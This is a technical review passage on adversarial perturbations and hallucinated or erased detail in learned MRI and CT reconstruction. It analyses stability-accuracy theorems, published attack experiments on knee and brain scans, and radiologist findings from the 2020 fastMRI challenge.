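This function is steepest halfway between the two measurements, where the amplification is 0.01/(4σ²). With σ = 0.001, the amplification is 2,500, because the method can reliably tell the two images apart and switches sharply between them. With σ = 0.01 it is 25. With σ = 0.05 it is only 1, but the method then returns a second pixel of about 0.5 for both patients. Training with noise therefore makes the method more stable by giving up a detail that the noise would often have hidden anyway.

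### Why data consistency does not help

Comparing the image with the measurements does not expose a false detail here, because all four methods in the table are perfectly data-consistent. In every row, the first pixel plus a hundredth of the second equals y. When noise turns a measurement of 1 into 1.01, for example, the first method returns (1, 1), whose predicted measurement is exactly 1.01, so the comparison does not reveal the false pixel.

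The same happens in single-coil MRI. With a suitably scaled Fourier transform, every data-consistent reconstruction has the form

f(y) = Aᴴy + n(y)

where Aᴴy is the zero-filled image and n(y) lies in the null space. The two parts are orthogonal, so a perturbation δ changes the output by

‖f(y + δ) − f(y)‖² = ‖δ‖² + ‖n(y + δ) − n(y)‖²

Data consistency determines the first term, which has an amplification of exactly 1. Any further amplification comes from n, which the measurements do not constrain.

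The converse of the theorem also holds for data-consistent methods. Suppose a tiny change δ in the measurements y changes the output from w to a very different image w′. Data consistency means that Aw = y, so a patient who looked like w would produce the measurements y, and the method would return w. Similarly, it would recover w′ perfectly from y + δ. An unstable data-consistent method therefore recovers two very different images whose measurements almost coincide. Neither image has to come from the training set, and w′ may be a garbled picture that no patient could produce, so a network can be unstable even if its designers never trained it on two nearly indistinguishable scans.

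Data consistency does rule out some errors. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, prove that detail transfer can occur only when the false detail is almost invisible in the measurements, and they extend this result from linear to non-linear scanners. If a method matches the measurements y to within the noise limit ε, then the true image and the reconstruction both fit y to within ε, so their predicted measurements differ by less than 2ε. A false tumour that would change the measurements by more than that can't appear.

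The same researchers find the problem hard to avoid for details below that size. They prove that a method will transfer some small details if it is too stable, or if it is data-consistent and its reconstructions from the same measurements are too similar to one another. "Small" is relative to the spread of the feasible set, which is the set of all realistic images that fit the measurements.

The second condition matters for diffusion models, whose reconstructions vary from run to run. In the two-pixel example, a diffusion model could return (1, 0) in some runs and (1, 1) in others, and a doctor could see from this that the data don't determine which image is correct. Iagaru and colleagues score the model by its worst image, so returning both images counts as a large error. This is too harsh if a radiologist sees all the runs, though it is sensible if they see only one.

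### How likely random noise is to cause harm

The theorem also explains why harmful perturbations occur in clusters, as Antun and colleagues had observed. If f is continuous, a very small change in the noise or the patient's anatomy changes the output only slightly. The theorem's conditions are strict inequalities, so they still hold after a small enough change. The same false detail therefore appears for every perturbation in a small ball around the harmful one and for every image in a small ball around x.

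Gaussian noise can land anywhere, so it has a nonzero probability of landing in any such ball. Gottschling and colleagues describe hallucinations and instabilities as "not rare events" where they occur. But how small that probability is depends greatly on the shape of the harmful region.

Suppose first that only perturbations in one ball do harm. With 16,384 measurements, Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ has a typical norm of 128σ. Even if the ball's radius is half of that, the chance that the noise lands in it is below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ by a standard bound, which is too small for any hospital ever to see it happen.

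Suppose instead that the method returns whichever of the two images, with or without the tumour, fits the data better. The answer then depends only on the part of the noise that points along the tumour's measurements, and noise in the other 16,383 directions has no effect. The answer is wrong when that part points towards the wrong image and exceeds 0.0028, half of 0.0056. This happens in 16% of scans if σ is 0.0028, about 0.26% if σ is 0.001, and about one in 100 million if σ is 0.0005.

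Iagaru and colleagues summarise the earlier theorems as saying that over-accurate reconstructions cause hallucinations "with high probability". The first calculation shows that this doesn't follow from the existence of a ball, but the second shows how it can be true when the noise is comparable in size to the detail's effect on the data. Only tests with random noise can show which case a particular network is closer to.

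### Whether real scans meet the conditions

The theorem applies when a method recovers two images well even though their scanner measurements are nearly identical. Gottschling and colleagues created such pairs for their experiments by designing details close to the null space and adding them to the training data. This is a fair way to demonstrate the mechanism, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training sets contain such pairs.

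Scans of two different patients almost never form a nearly indistinguishable pair, because their overall shape and brightness differ and the centre of k-space records those differences clearly. A more plausible pair is a scan and the same scan with a lesion added. A good network should recover both, even if it trained on neither. Most lesions leave a much stronger trace in the measurements than the designed tumour does. At acceleration 4, even a single bright pixel requires an amplification of only 2, and a large, smooth lesion requires less. A lesion requires an amplification of 71 only if almost all of its energy falls on wave patterns that the scanner skipped.

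Some types of scan make it easy to find pairs of different images that produce nearly the same measurements. In limited-angle CT, two images of ordinary anatomy can form such a pair if they differ only in edges that barely register in the sinogram. High acceleration in MRI also makes these pairs more likely, because the scanner skips more spatial frequencies.

The theorem's other condition is accuracy, which real networks often fail to meet when researchers measure error over the whole image. In the tests by Genzel and colleagues, the unrolled network's relative error on knee scans was about 7% even without a perturbation. A 256 × 256 scan with a root-mean-square brightness of 0.3 has an ℓ2 norm of 77, so a 7% error has a norm of 5.4. The 4 × 4 lesion in the earlier example has a norm of 1.2. Since 1.2 − 2 × 5.4 is negative, the theorem puts no limit on a method that recovers this lesion.

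Measuring the error only in the region around the lesion avoids this difficulty. The proof uses only the triangle inequality, which still holds when the norm ignores every pixel outside a chosen region. A norm restricted this way is a seminorm, and Iagaru and colleagues state their results for seminorms. If the reconstruction inside the region is accurate both with and without the lesion, the bound applies even if the rest of the image is poor.

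### How classical methods escape, and what they lose

Some classical methods also satisfy the theorem's conditions. The CG-SENSE formula, which has no regulariser, recovers every image exactly from noiseless data. It must therefore amplify the worst-case data perturbation by the largest value of ‖z‖/‖Az‖ over all image changes z, which is why it failed when Zhang and colleagues attacked it.

Sparse regularisation can avoid the conditions. Suppose every image of interest has at most s non-zero wavelet coefficients. The difference z between two such images has at most 2s. If the scanner's design ensures that

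‖z‖ ≤ C‖Az‖ for every z with at most 2s non-zero coefficients

then two different images of this kind can never have nearly the same measurements. Recovering all of them exactly need not require an amplification above C. Compressed sensing guarantees rest on conditions of this type.

The same explanation fits the spikes that Alaifari and colleagues produced in total-variation images. When the scanner samples a sixth of k-space, ‖z‖/‖Az‖ for a single bright pixel is √6, or about 2.4. Total variation recovers images both with and without such a pixel, so the theorem implies that it must have some instability, but only a small amount.

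The designed tumour has a ratio of 71. If C is 10, the images with and without it can't both be sparse enough for the guarantee to cover them. A method with an amplification of at most 10 must make errors totalling at least 0.344 across the two images. A sparse method will usually make these errors by leaving the tumour out, and it is stable because it fails to recover images of that kind.

In sparse regularisation, mathematicians choose the class of images to recover and can check it against A. For a trained network, this class depends on the training data and the optimiser, and standard training does not include a check for whether two images in the class are nearly indistinguishable. Antun and Colbrook (2021) discuss this as "kernel awareness" (the kernel is the null space) in the lecture series *On the barriers of AI and the trade-off between stability and accuracy*.

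### Stable networks that no algorithm can find

Gottschling and colleagues show that it is difficult in general to train a network that strikes the best possible balance between accuracy and stability, and that for certain problems it may be impossible to construct the optimal method.

Antun and Colbrook list three ways a search for a good network can fail. The network may not exist, it may exist but no algorithm can construct it, or an algorithm can construct it but needs far too much training data. Approximation theorems mostly rule out the first, since networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as required.

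Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, proved that the other two really happen. For any whole numbers K > 2 and M, they construct well-conditioned problems for which an accurate network exists but:

- no algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can compute a network correct to K digits with a probability above one half;
- an algorithm can compute a network correct to K − 1 digits, but no limit on the amount of training data is ever enough;
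- an algorithm can compute a network correct to K − 2 digits from at most M training examples.

A simplified example shows how a good answer can exist even when it can't be obtained. Suppose a scanner has the matrix A = [a, 1], the measurement is 1, and the sparse solution minimises |x₁| + |x₂| subject to ax₁ + x₂ = 1. The solution is (1/a, 0) if a is slightly above 1 and (0, 1) if a is slightly below 1. If a is exactly 1, every mixture of the two is equally good.

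A computer can read only finitely many digits of the number a. If it has read 1.000, any further digits it reads may also be zeros, and it must eventually stop and return an answer. The true value could still lie on either side of 1, so the solution it returns may be wrong. For each value of a there is a trivial network that returns the right answer, but no procedure always finds that network. Guessing at random succeeds half the time, which gives some intuition for the one half in the theorem.

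Gottschling and colleagues show that the troublesome pairs rule out some combinations of accuracy and stability. Colbrook and colleagues identify a different obstacle, which is that some networks exist but can't be computed. Neither result establishes that training must fail on clinical MRI. The second concerns specially constructed problems, and scanner noise usually limits how many digits are useful. However, K can be as small as 3, in which case even two correct digits require unlimited data, so the barrier can affect useful levels of precision.

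*Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, a preprint by Colbrook and colleagues, also identifies conditions under which an algorithm can compute a stable network. It introduces fast iterative restarted networks (FIRENETs), proves that they are stable and checks this numerically. A FIRENET unrolls a solver for sparse regularisation into layers and restarts the solver at intervals from its latest answer. Its weights come from A and the solver's formulas, so it doesn't have to learn them from earlier scans.

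The guarantee requires images that are close to sparse and a scanner that keeps sparse images distinguishable, as in the condition with C above. In outline, it has the form

‖f(y) − x‖ ≤ C′ × (‖e‖ + s(x) + τ)

where C′ is a constant, e is the noise, s(x) measures how far the image is from being sparse, and τ is the error left because the network has a finite number of layers. The restarts make τ shrink exponentially. If each cycle halves it, ten cycles reduce it by a factor of about 1,000, so high accuracy doesn't require an extremely deep network.

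FIRENETs show that neural networks are not inherently unstable. They are stable because they compute what a classical method would compute, and they have the same weakness. An image with a detail that is far from sparse has a large s(x), and the bound then does not rule out the network losing the detail. FIRENETs also lack the main advantage of learned reconstruction, which is that a network can learn from earlier scans about anatomy that no simple sparsity rule describes.

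## Experiments that make a reconstruction erase or invent detail

Most attacks on reconstruction aim to make the whole image as wrong as possible. A clean-looking scan with one structure missing or added may be more dangerous for a patient, and several experiments have tried to produce such scans.

### Searching for features that a network erases

In a public competition on fastMRI data, the leading networks lost some meniscal tears and small bony growths without any adversarial attack. Cheng, Calivá and colleagues (2020) at the University of California, San Francisco, considered two explanations for these failures in *Addressing The False Negative Problem of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*. Undersampling might have removed the features from the data, in which case the network could at best guess them from other changes in the anatomy. Or the features might have left a weakened trace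 that the network failed to use because it had rarely seen anything similar in training.

The team described its method more fully in a follow-up study, Calivá, Cheng and colleagues (2020), *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*. The attack adds a small visible feature to a knee scan, so the correct reconstruction should contain that feature. For each image, the researchers took these steps:

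1. Generate a random shape of ten connected pixels and place it at a random position in the central 120 × 120 pixels of the scan.
2. Simulate the undersampled measurements of the altered scan and reconstruct the image.
3. Compare the reconstruction with the altered full scan, counting only the feature and a margin of five pixels around it.
4. Repeat this for 11 features and keep the one with the largest error.

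With v for the added feature and T for a mask that covers it and its margin, the search maximises

‖T ⊙ (f(A(x + v)) − (x + v))‖² / ‖T ⊙ (x + v)‖²

The margin catches features that blend into the background. The researchers counted a feature as erased when this error exceeded 0.25, because they had observed that features disappeared above that value. Some features with smaller errors may also have disappeared, so the researchers consider their rates conservative. They also tried to improve each feature's position step by step, using gradients estimated from small shifts, but random search worked better.

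They attacked a U-Net and I-RIM, a recurrent network that had won the competition's single-coil knee track. They then retrained both networks, once with the synthetic features and once with extra weight on real lesions. The table gives the percentage of images in which the search found an erased feature.

| Network and training | Acceleration 4 | Acceleration 8 |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, standard | 88.9% | 93.0% |
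| U-Net, synthetic features | 3.4% | 13.4% |
| U-Net, real lesions | 88.1% | 93.0% |
| I-RIM, standard | 10.6% | 91.0% |
| I-RIM, synthetic features | 0.01% | 2.9% |
| I-RIM, real lesions | 17.4% | 92.8% |

The attack succeeds on an image if the network erases any of the 11 features. If all images were equally vulnerable, a success rate of 88.9% would mean that the standard U-Net erased about 18% of randomly placed features, since 1 − 0.82¹¹ ≈ 0.89. If some images were more vulnerable than others, the share would be higher. The U-Net therefore erases such features often enough that it takes very little searching to find one it erases. For I-RIM at acceleration 4, the same calculation gives about 1%.

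Features found by attacking one network also tend to work against the other. Cheng and colleagues report in their conference slides that those found on the U-Net succeeded against I-RIM 89.48% of the time. That is close to the success rate of direct attacks on I-RIM at acceleration 8 and far above the rate at acceleration 4, so the figure is probably for acceleration 8.

### Whether the measurements still contained the features

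The researchers tested the first explanation by checking whether adding a feature changed the zero-filled image by more than a noise threshold. More than 99% of the features did. But adding a feature v changes the zero-filled image by AᴴAv whatever else is in the scan, so this check shows only that the feature left a trace, which might still be too ambiguous to identify it. The size of the trace also predicted erasure poorly, with a correlation of −0.14 with the error.

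Retraining provides better evidence. A U-Net with the same design, trained on synthetic features, reconstructed them in most scans from measurements with the same undersampling. It could not have done this if undersampling had removed the features completely. In these tests at least, the standard U-Net had failed to use information that was in the measurements.

The researchers added a random-search attack to each training step and gave the error around the feature ten times the weight of the ordinary loss. Overall image quality hardly changed, with the U-Net's SSIM at acceleration 4 falling from 0.721 to 0.719. They trained the U-Net only on features of exactly the size used in the test, because its training failed to converge when they allowed sizes of 10 to 1,000 pixels. They were able to train I-RIM on that wider range.

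The erasure rate can't show whether retraining also made the networks more likely to invent small features. A network that has learned to reconstruct bright specks might turn noise into a speck, and a few false pixels would hardly change the SSIM.

### Real knee lesions

Calivá and colleagues measured errors on real disease using fastMRI knee scans in which a radiologist on the team had drawn boxes around cartilage, meniscus and bone-marrow lesions and cysts. Training on synthetic features changed the average error inside the boxes by less than 2% for either network at either acceleration. At acceleration 4, for example, the U-Net's normalised squared error rose from 0.0521 to 0.0528, although its erasure rate for synthetic features had fallen from 88.9% to 3.4%.

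Training I-RIM on the boxed lesions had the opposite effect. Its error on real lesions fell by about 9% at both accelerations, but at acceleration 4 the attack with synthetic features succeeded more often than before. Ten-pixel shapes apparently don't represent real lesions well. The researchers conclude much the same and suggest basing the features on medical knowledge of what lesions look like.

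They also trained SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, to decide whether a patch of a scan contained an abnormality. In patches of 32 × 32 pixels at acceleration 4, the classifier missed 10.3% of abnormal patches reconstructed by the standard U-Net and 9.8% of those reconstructed by the retrained one, a relative reduction of 4.8%, which is the figure given in the abstract. The difference between the two sets of classifications was not statistically significant. The patches also overlapped heavily and came from fewer than 100 validation scans, so they are not independent cases.

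The classifier may not reliably show whether a lesion survived reconstruction. It missed 13.9% of abnormal patches in the fully sampled scans but only 5.5% in I-RIM's reconstructions from a quarter of the data, even though the undersampled data can't contain more information about the lesions than the full data. The classifier was more likely to label any patch in the reconstructions abnormal, and the share of healthy patches it classified correctly fell from 65.9% to 52.3%.

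A similar shift in the other direction, towards labelling patches healthy, can make a reconstruction look worse than it is. In patches of 64 × 64 pixels, the classifier missed 21.6% of abnormalities in full scans and 39.9% in the standard U-Net's images at acceleration 8. But it also correctly identified more of the healthy patches, up from 80.5% to 88.6%, and its AUC fell only from 0.879 to 0.861. Some lesions probably became harder to see, but much of the rise in missed lesions came from the classifier's shift towards labelling patches healthy.

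A radiologist who inspected the reconstructions saw only a slight improvement from retraining. The conference slides show one small cartilage lesion that the standard U-Net blurred into a bright area. The retrained U-Net preserved it, though less clearly than the full scan. Calivá and colleagues acknowledge that a formal study would need several readers. They used emulated single-coil data. They also did not attack a classical method, so the experiments can't show whether sparse regularisation would have kept the features that the U-Net erased.

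### Attacks on marked injuries

Morshuis and colleagues used multi-coil knee data showing real injuries. They perturbed the measurements to distort the reconstruction as much as possible inside boxes drawn around abnormalities. The network may therefore alter the injury while the rest of the knee still looks convincing.

The researchers attacked a U-Net and VarNet at accelerations of 4 and 8, using ten gradient steps and perturbations of up to 2.5% of each coil's signal. The publicly available weights for both networks had been trained on data that included the validation scans, so the researchers trained new copies. To fit these into memory, they halved the channels in both networks and reduced VarNet from 12 rounds to 8. They expected the full-size versions to behave similarly but had not yet tested them.

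VarNet produced better images than the U-Net at every perturbation size, but the SSIM inside the boxes fell at a similar rate for both. The researchers found this surprising because VarNet repeatedly compares its image with the measurements. Zhang and colleagues' experiment on CG-SENSE suggests a reason, since data-consistency steps can themselves amplify errors when several coils overlap.

A senior radiologist helped interpret examples at acceleration 8. One patient had a mild sprain of the anterior cruciate ligament in the knee. After a 2% perturbation, the U-Net's image showed a thickened, swollen ligament that a doctor could mistake for an acute injury, while VarNet's image could instead suggest an old tear. Adding the same kind of perturbation to the full measurements barely changed the image reconstructed from them.

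In a second patient, the ligament had ruptured. An attack aimed at that region made VarNet show the ligament as more uniform and better defined, so a doctor might miss the rupture. An attack on the whole image at the same noise level changed the ligament much less. This helps explain why Genzel and colleagues, whose main attacks targeted the whole image, found the centre of the knee mostly intact. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery* (2024) applies localised attacks to chest CT as well.

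Of all the experiments, these examples come closest to a clinical error, because they involve real injuries and plausible wrong diagnoses. But they are selected cases that the researchers discussed with a radiologist, not a series of scans that the radiologist read without knowing which had been attacked. They show that such a misdiagnosis is possible but don't measure how often it would happen.

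Morshuis and colleagues measured the background noise in their scans and found it similar in size to their perturbations. They argue that harmful noise could therefore plausibly occur in practice. The similar size is weak evidence for this, because random noise would often do harm only if a great many perturbations of that size were harmful, and finding some with a gradient search doesn't show that.

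### Small rotations

In the second attack, Morshuis and colleagues rotated the scan instead of adding noise, then simulated the measurements. They tried every angle from −5° to 5° in steps of 0.1° and kept the one that caused the most damage inside the box. Patients never lie at exactly the same angle, so this kind of change happens in hospitals.

The rotations lowered the SSIM substantially but did less damage than the noise, as expected from a search over 101 angles instead of hundreds of thousands of values. In one example at acceleration 8, a rotation of −4.9° made the U-Net show a fuzzy ligament, which could lead a doctor to diagnose a tear instead of a mild sprain. The same rotation had a negligible effect on the fully sampled image. The quality changed smoothly with the angle, and angles near the worst one also caused damage, so a patient would not have to lie at exactly −4.9° for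 the problem to appear.

It is less clear that the network is at fault. Rotating an image also rotates its Fourier transform, while the scanner keeps sampling the same lines of k-space. A wave pattern 160 steps from the centre of k-space moves about 14 lines sideways when the image turns by 5°. At acceleration 8, the scanner skips most of the outer lines, so the rotation can move information about the ligament from a measured line to a skipped one. Every reconstruction method would then have less information about the ligament.

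The fully sampled image can't be used to tell whether the U-Net or the sampling pattern made the ligament fuzzy, because it has no skipped lines. It would help to reconstruct the same rotated, undersampled data with a classical method such as total variation. If that showed a clear ligament at −4.9°, the U-Net would have failed to use available information. If the ligament became fuzzy there too, the cause would more likely be the sampling pattern. The result is the same for the patient, but a network failure calls for a better network, while a sampling problem calls for different or additional measurements.

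### Drawing a white line into a scan

Buğday and colleagues tried to add a white line to the centre of the reconstruction. Their targeted attack rewards the line and penalises changes elsewhere. The search starts from random noise and takes 150 gradient-sign steps of 10⁻⁷, resetting any value that exceeds the budget of 10⁻⁶. It changes only the real part of each complex k-space value, which the researchers found sufficient, and keeps the best perturbation it finds.

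The experiments used pretrained U-Nets and VarNets on fastMRI data. The table compares each image before and after the attack, first for zero-filling and then for the network.

| Network and scans | NRMSE, zero-filled | NRMSE, network | PSNR, network | SSIM, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, single-coil knee | 0.01 | 0.17 | 34.2 dB | 0.95 |
| U-Net, multi-coil knee | 0.02 | 0.23 | 28.5 dB | 0.82 |
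| U-Net, multi-coil brain | 0.01 | 0.76 | 26.0 dB | 0.68 |
| VarNet, multi-coil knee | 0.02 | 0.42 | 31.7 dB | 0.93 |
| VarNet, multi-coil brain | 0.01 | 0.10 | 41.7 dB | 0.98 |

The relative change in the network's image is roughly 10 to 80 times that in the zero-filled image. The exact ratios are uncertain because the input values are rounded to one digit. They are still good evidence that the networks amplified the perturbations, but much weaker evidence that they produced the intended line.

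On the brain scans, the U-Net's SSIM has a standard deviation of 0.34, so some images changed drastically and others very little. VarNet's average SSIM of 0.98 could mean either that it added a neat line or that the attack mostly failed. At its PSNR of 41.7 dB, the squared changes across a 320 × 320 image add up to about 7, on a scale where peak brightness is 1. A 28-pixel line 0.5 brighter than its surroundings would account for that total, but so would a faint haze with no line. Buğday and colleagues note that the false details may not always be very visible.

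A direct test would measure the brightness along the line before and after the attack and report how often the brightness reached, say, half of the intended value.

### Checking the budget and the final loss

Buğday and colleagues treat a final loss of 10⁻⁸ as the sign of success, and we can use their results to check whether that loss is really small. In the single-coil scans, the attack changed each k-space value by at most 10⁻⁶. With a suitably scaled Fourier transform, the root-mean-square change in the zero-filled image is then also at most 10⁻⁶. That change was about 1% of the image's root-mean-square brightness, so the brightness must have been around 10⁻⁴ or less.

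The loss averages squared differences, so a completely black reconstruction would have a loss of about 10⁻⁸ outside the line, no larger than the values the researchers call negligible.

This estimate depends on how the software scales the Fourier transform, but the NRMSE supports the same conclusion regardless of scaling. For the U-Net on brain scans, an average NRMSE of 0.76 means the mean squared change was at least 0.76² ≈ 58% of the image's mean squared brightness, averaged over the scans. A short line could account for only a small part of that change, so the term that penalises changes elsewhere must often have been large compared with the image itself, even if its numerical value looked small.

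The 10⁻⁶ budget is also larger than it looks. The perturbations changed the zero-filled images by 1–2%, which is within the range used in other reconstruction studies.

Another problem with the published pseudocode is that it limits the real part of every perturbed k-space value to between 0 and 1 before each reconstruction. That makes sense for the pixels of a photograph, but about half of k-space values have negative real parts. Setting these to zero would typically remove about a quarter of the signal's energy, a relative change of around 50%. The reported change in the zero-filled images was only 1–2%, so the tested measurements can't have gone through this step.

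The clipping step may be a mistake only in the printed version. Or the search may have used it while the final tests did not, since the formula for the reported metrics adds the perturbation to the original data without clipping. In that case, the researchers would have optimised each perturbation for badly damaged measurements and then applied it to intact ones. The networks' large responses would still be real, but there would be little reason to expect a line in the right place. The researchers' released code should show which version they ran.

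### What the white-line attack supports

A white line tests whether an attacker can control the output, but a radiologist would probably recognise a bright straight line as an artefact. Buğday and colleagues place more weight on the unplanned changes around the line, such as false grooves in the brain and altered knee joints, which they describe as "biologically plausible distortions that could mislead expert interpretation". They marked these areas themselves, in examples chosen because the attack had succeeded. No radiologist read the images, so the claim that they could mislead experts remains a hypothesis. The knee examples of Morshuis and colleagues are better evidence that an attacked image can mislead a doctor.

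Buğday and colleagues also conclude that noise alone can easily create false details, but their experiment searches for harmful perturbations and doesn't measure how common they are. Their algorithm starts from random noise within the same budget, which already provides a simple control. Comparing the reconstruction at that starting point with the one after 150 steps would show how much of the damage requires an attacker.

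### Comparing the network with total variation

The same study tried to detect attacks without the original scan by reconstructing each set of measurements twice, once with the network and once with total variation. If the perturbation misled only the network, the two images should disagree more than usual.

Buğday and colleagues measured the disagreement with PSNR, NRMSE and SSIM. For every metric, the values for attacked and clean scans overlapped almost completely, so no threshold could separate them reliably. The one partial exception was the SSIM for the U-Net on multi-coil brain scans, where the attacked images had an unusual peak near 10%. The researchers disregard this peak because it appeared nowhere else, but it may be real because the attack damaged that group most.

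The failure was predictable for a short line, because all three metrics average over the whole image. The result rules out a comparison based on such averages, but it is little evidence against one that looks for the largest disagreement in any small region, where a line could stand out. That comparison would also flag real details that the network shows correctly but total variation smooths away. An attacker who knew about the check could also add evading it to the attack's objective. For the same reason, Buğday and colleagues did not train a network to detect attacks, and they call for detectors with mathematical guarantees.

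### Attacks through the whole imaging chain

Hospitals may pass a reconstructed image straight to software that looks for disease. An attacker could then perturb the measurements in order to change the software's answer, without caring what the image looks like. If h is the diagnostic network and c the correct diagnosis, the attacker looks for the δ that

maximises ℓ(h(f(y + δ)), c) subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

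The gradient passes back through the diagnostic network to the image and then through the reconstruction network to the measurements. Replacing ℓ with a segmentation loss gives the corresponding attack on a segmentation network.

Wu, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Lung Nodule Detection in Computed Tomography*, built a system of this kind for CT. One network turned simulated X-ray projections into an image, and a second searched the image for lung nodules. They trained the networks one after the other, then briefly together, so that the reconstruction learned to preserve the features the detector used. With 144 projections, the system was about as sensitive to nodules as a reference detector working on fully sampled images. They did not attack the system, but one that can be trained end to end also gives a white-box attacker the gradients needed for the search above.

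Genzel and colleagues demonstrated such an attack on a small scale with handwritten digits, but their experiment doesn't establish how large a perturbation a medical scan would require.

A rough calculation suggests that a stable reconstruction would do little to protect a diagnostic network from attack. In single-coil MRI, a data-consistent method has the form f(y) = Aᴴy + n(y), where n(y) is the unmeasured part of the image, so a perturbation δ of the measurements adds Aᴴδ to the measured part. Even if n doesn't change, the attacker can add any pattern made from the measured frequencies to the image. At acceleration 4, these are a quarter of all frequencies. If the diagnostic network is equally sensitive to every frequency, restricting the attack to that quarter halves the effect of a perturbation of a given ℓ2 size, because √(1/4) = 1/2. The attacker would then need a perturbation only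 about twice as large as one applied to the finished image.

Reconstruction networks that aren't strictly data-consistent could remove the pattern as noise or amplify it. To find out which network causes a wrong diagnosis, researchers could attack the diagnostic network directly and record the smallest image change that reverses its diagnosis. If an attack on the measurements uses a perturbation of about that size and changes the image by about as much, the weakness lies in the diagnostic network. If a far smaller perturbation of the measurements has the same effect, the reconstruction has amplified it.

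## False detail in learned reconstructions when nobody attacks

The attacks described so far search for the worst case. They don't measure how often a reconstruction contains false detail when nobody has tampered with the data, which a hospital also needs to know.

### Choosing the worst of 100 noisy scans

In the 2020 preprint of *The troublesome kernel*, Gottschling and colleagues tried to connect the two questions. They took Deep MRI, the unrolled network that had failed under tiny perturbations, and replaced the optimised perturbation with random Gaussian noise. They drew 100 noise vectors, added each one to the same image, simulated the measurements and reconstructed them, then kept the vector that produced the largest artefact. They repeated this with 20 new vectors, and finally with a single vector, so that there was no selection. The network introduced a false dark area. They also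 ran sparse regularisation on the same measurements for comparison.

In single-coil MRI, adding the noise to the image is a reasonable model of scanner noise, because it makes little difference whether the noise is added to the image or the measurements.

The experiment shows that a visible false structure can appear without an optimiser. This rules out the most reassuring possibility, that harmful perturbations are so rare that no hospital would ever meet one. But choosing the worst result says little about how often it happens. If an artefact appears with probability p in each scan, the worst of n scans contains it with probability

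1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each draw has probability p of producing an artefact, the chance of at least one in 100 draws is 63% when p is 1%, and still 5% when p is only 0.05%. Finding one bad case among 100 therefore suggests a rate above roughly 0.05%, but the true rate could be 1% or 50%. An artefact in a single draw would be much stronger evidence, because it would suggest a rate above 5%. Counting the artefacts in all 100 reconstructions would be better still. The rate also depends on how strong the noise is compared with a real scanner's, and on the network, since an attack had already shown this one to be unstable.

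Genzel and colleagues found that other networks perform well on average with random noise, but a good average doesn't rule out small false structures in a few scans.

Haller et al. (2025) dismiss the attack results in their review, *The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, arguing that noise tailored to a network is "vanishingly unlikely to occur" in real life. This is a good reply to the optimised perturbations, but it doesn't address the random-noise experiment or errors unrelated to noise.

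### The 2020 fastMRI challenge

Much of the evidence on such errors comes from a public competition, reported in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020). Eight groups made 19 submissions. They could train their networks only on fastMRI data, which for the brain came entirely from Siemens scanners. The organisers tested the networks on 894 brain scans whose full data they had withheld. Two tracks used Siemens scans, one at fourfold acceleration and the other at eightfold, and a "Transfer" track used GE and Philips scans at fourfold acceleration.

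In each track, the three submissions with the highest SSIM went to six radiologists with 9 to 16 years of experience. A neuroradiologist had picked six cases per track, most of them showing disease or the effects of surgery. The radiologists did not know which team had produced which image, and they ranked the three reconstructions of each case by how well they showed the abnormality visible in the full scan. This task was closer to clinical work than the one in the 2019 knee contest. *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (2020) reports that radiologists in that contest ranked overall image quality.

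The readers also scored artefacts and sharpness from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), and a score of 3 meant the problem would affect diagnosis. The table gives the averages.

| Track and team | SSIM | Rank (1–3) | Artefacts | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Acceleration 4:* AIRS Medical | 0.964 | 1.36 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Neurospin | 0.959 | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| ATB | 0.960 | 2.22 | 1.75 | 1.97 |
| *Acceleration 8:* AIRS Medical | 0.952 | 1.28 | 1.67 | 1.89 |
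| Neurospin | 0.942 | 2.25 | 1.86 | 2.72 |
| ATB | 0.944 | 2.28 | 1.92 | 2.56 |
| *Transfer:* AIRS Medical | 0.940 | 1.11 | 1.42 | 1.83 |
| MRRecon | 0.930 | 1.97 | 1.61 | 2.41 |
| ResoNNance | 0.913 | 2.78 | 3.08 | 2.86 |

The radiologists sometimes struggled to see any important difference between the finalists at acceleration 4, but several of them said that none of the images at acceleration 8 would be acceptable. They seem to have objected mainly to lost detail, because their scores for sharpness were much worse than at acceleration 4 while their scores for artefacts were only slightly worse. The comparison is rough because the neuroradiologist had deliberately chosen cases with subtler disease for acceleration 4 than for acceleration 8.

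Muckley and colleagues don't count the abnormalities that the networks missed in 2020. When they say that every submission began to miss pathology at acceleration 8, they are referring to the 2019 knee contest, in which leading networks lost meniscal tears.

The radiologists did notice invented structures in all three tracks:

- At acceleration 4, Neurospin's network drew a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had distorted the magnetic field nearby.
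- At acceleration 8, ATB's network added a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid. It also blurred the edges of a tumour-like mass.
- In the Transfer track, ResoNNance's network added a false vessel or sulcus (one of the grooves in the brain's surface).

In other cases, a network replaced an abnormality with what looked like normal anatomy. This is arguably the worst kind of error, because a radiologist has no reason to question the result.

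The review *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* says that many of the top models in the contest hallucinated. This is a fair description of the models, since the three published examples come from three of the five finalist teams, but it doesn't indicate what share of scans was affected. The organisers knew of no automatic way to detect such errors, and they give examples instead of a rate.

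SSIM was a good guide to the best network but little help in finding false details. In 16 of the 18 cases, the radiologists' favourite was the finalist with the highest SSIM, but images with invented structures also had high scores. Another team's SSIM fell by about 0.3 because it had set the empty air around the head to nearly zero, while the reference images contained noise there. In 2019, one participant had built a separate network to put that noise back.

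The finalists all used unrolled networks or closely related ones, so building the physics of the scan into the network did not prevent false detail in practice. The contest results can't establish whether learned methods make more such mistakes than classical ones, because the radiologists didn't review any classical reconstructions.

### Errors with commercial products

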